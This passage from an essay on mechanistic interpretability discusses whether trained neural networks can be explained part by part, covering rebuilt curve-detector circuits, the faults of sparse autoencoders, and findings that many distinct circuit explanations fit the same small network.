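However, a system that is impossible to compress can still be easy to divide into parts. An encyclopedia contains far more facts than anyone could derive from a few principles, but a reader can understand the entry on balloons without the entry on bridges. Lillicrap and Kording's argument makes a short account of a whole network unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an account made of many separate pieces.

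A description of how a network was trained also leaves out much of what people want to know about it. The clustering experiments showed that networks with the same architecture and objective can end up organised differently if they start from different weights. The training code for an image classifier does not reveal whether the finished network recognises aeroplanes partly by their blue backgrounds, because that also depends on the data, which are the longest part of the description. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the question of whether an account of vision would have to include all of ImageNet, and expresses the hope for a shorter description of the properties that make certain sets of weights work.

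Lillicrap and Kording do not rule out explaining a trained network part by part, but they suggest a demanding test for such an explanation. People who understood the network in the right terms would be able to write code that builds one without training.

### A circuit taken apart and rebuilt

Researchers have passed a version of this test for one small part of a network. Kästner and Crook use this case to argue that AI researchers should borrow the coordinated strategies of the life sciences. They think that researchers cannot understand how a system works by combining separate tools that each answer one question about one decision.

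Their example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron, and used these images to sort the neurons into families that respond to similar features. They then followed the weights backwards from the curve detectors. Simple edge filters combine to form detectors for short lines, which feed into detectors for longer lines and early curves, and then into the final curve detectors.

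The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that the neurons responded to particular curved objects instead of curves in general. They presented artificial curves and found that the responses did not depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in. They then set the weights of a new circuit by hand according to their explanation, and it responded to images much as the original did.

Rebuilding a part from its explanation is stronger evidence than showing that the part matters. It also weakens the argument from size, since a few sentences were enough to describe tens of thousands of parameters. The description could be short because the same pattern repeats for curves at different angles. But early vision may be unusually easy to explain this way, and similar responses do not show that the rebuilt circuit would affect the rest of the classifier exactly as the original does.

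Kästner and Crook expect findings about one model to carry over to others, so such detailed work on one model would help explain others. They also point out that neural network researchers have advantages biologists lack, including complete access to the weights and the ability to repeat any experiment exactly.

### Whether there is an explanation to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network that performs well on new data contains an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can try to extract. Such a network must have learned regularities in its training data, and on their view the explanation is the internal steps by which it uses them.

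An explanation is called explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition by a method based on Fourier transforms, which use waves of different frequencies. An account in which the transformer added digits and carried would give the right answers but would not be explanatorily faithful.

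This standard doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the result. A complete list of the network's calculations matches every activation but explains almost nothing to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they say that convincing evidence against the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider the whole project.

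Even if the conjecture is true, explanation by parts also requires assigning the steps of a network's algorithm to separate parts of the network. People might understand the algorithm and still be unable to do this.

### Choosing the parts

Sharkey and colleagues consider how best to divide a network an unsolved problem. They conclude that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers, since neurons and heads often serve several purposes and a representation may span several layers. Their review lists many faults in the most popular alternative, sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

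Researchers have seen features split in transcoders. In a larger dictionary, a feature for cats may become several features for individual breeds. A general feature can also develop odd exceptions. For example, a feature for words that begin with E may not activate on "elephant" because another feature already covers elephants. If researchers keep enlarging the dictionary and making it sparser, they could end up with a lookup table that has one feature for every example.

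The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had them. In this case, failing to find a part reflected the choice of training text and did not show that the network lacked the part.

Sharkey and colleagues also say that the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature. They note that even confused concepts can be useful, so this need not stop progress. But without one, it is hard to know whether a decomposition failed because the network has no parts or because researchers looked for the wrong kind.

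### Many explanations for one network

There may also be too many ways to divide a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They trained small networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for a computer to check a very large number of possible explanations.

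A simple invented network shows how several explanations can fit. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and three neurons:

n₁ = *a* + *b*, n₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), n₃ = ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*).

Its output is n₁ − 3n₂ − n₃ + 1, and an output above 1.5 counts as "yes".

| Inputs that are 1 | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Output | Output without n₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
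| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network answers correctly with or without n₃, so it contains at least two perfect circuits. The meaning of n₁ is also unclear. If any value above ½ counts as "on", n₁ detects at least one input, and the network answers "yes" when n₁ is on and n₂ is off. If only values above 1½ count, n₁ detects both inputs, and the network answers "yes" when n₁ and n₃ are both off. Both accounts give the right answer for every pair of inputs.

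An intervention can rule out the second account. When exactly one input is 1, an experimenter can raise n₁ from 1 to 2. The second account then predicts "no", but the output is 3, which means "yes".

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale in a network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations in which every neuron acted as a logic gate consistent with its inputs, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

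They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations on one input with those from another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 matches that passed this test perfectly. Interventions can therefore rule out some explanations and still leave many that pass.

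As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Large models have more neurons than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it is unclear whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

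On more realistic data, a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. Each can be combined with the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

These totals count many closely related explanations separately. Two circuits that differ by one unimportant neuron count as two explanations, and so does the same algorithm found in two sets of neurons. If a network has redundant copies of a mechanism, a researcher should find it in several places. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove some duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that simplicity did not single out one explanation. They suggest stricter tests that account for every component, including those left out of the circuit. The tests on combinations of supposedly unneeded parameter components follow a similar idea.

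These results are not evidence that networks are irreducible, because the networks had thousands of possible explanations rather than none. But the results make it harder to combine explanations. If one team explains the early layers and another the late layers, each explanation may be valid alone, but the two may assign incompatible meanings to the neurons between those layers.

### Different parts for different purposes

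Sharkey and colleagues write of carving a network "at its joints", but Williams and colleagues question whether a network should have one correct decomposition, since scientists routinely divide the same system in several ways. A neuroscientist can treat a brain cell's firing as a single step in one explanation and break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Which division is better depends on whether the aim is to control an output, understand generalisation or detect deception.

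The first four-neuron network supports this view. It can be divided exactly either by task or into two chains, and each division predicts the results of different interventions.

Pluralism only partly answers Méloux and colleagues, because they fixed the purpose and the level of description before counting explanations. Some of the explanations they counted assign different computations to the same neuron in the same network. When two such explanations predict different results for an intervention, an experiment can decide between them. If they predict the same results for every intervention anyone cares about, choosing the more convenient one does little harm. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position, that an explanation must support prediction and control but need not be unique.

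Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its user's goals, even though they think there is something definite in the network to explain. A rough account may be enough to adjust a model's tone, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system would need a much more precise one.

### What remains if computation is distributed

If the only problem is that individual neurons serve several tasks, researchers can still explain a network part by part by treating directions in its activity, rather than neurons, as the parts. The subspaces found in recurrent networks show that this sometimes works. The main difficulty is finding the right directions and checking that the network uses them.

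If instead no change of coordinates separates a network's tasks, researchers may still be able to explain one behaviour at a time, because a behaviour can depend on a limited set of components even when other behaviours use the same ones. For example, they might explain how a model chooses between "is" and "are" after a certain kind of phrase, and predict the effect of changing a particular activation. Such an explanation would be valid only for the inputs it covers. Combining it with explanations of other behaviours would require studying how the behaviours interact, and an edit that corrected one behaviour could unexpectedly damage others.

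If a network were irreducible, people could still describe it as a whole. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a few summary quantities could replace the details of a capable network, but such a summary can work when the neurons are similar enough. In the networks that Newgas trained to compute ANDs, for example, no group of neurons belonged to any one pair of inputs, but a few sentences explain all the answers because nearly all the neurons follow the same simple pattern. For a network that stores millions of unrelated facts, a description of the whole would probably have to be statistical, such as how often the network makes a certain kind of mistake.

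Prediction does not require any of these explanations. A simple classifier trained on a model's activations may detect a dangerous request even if nobody knows how the model represents it. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. Among other things, the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. By this practical standard, a method has to be more useful than simpler alternatives, however well it seems to describe the model.

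Predictions based only on past behaviour are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. Kästner and Crook cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this failure. The researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. That discovery explained only a small part of the model, but it was enough to predict that other labels would cause similar errors.
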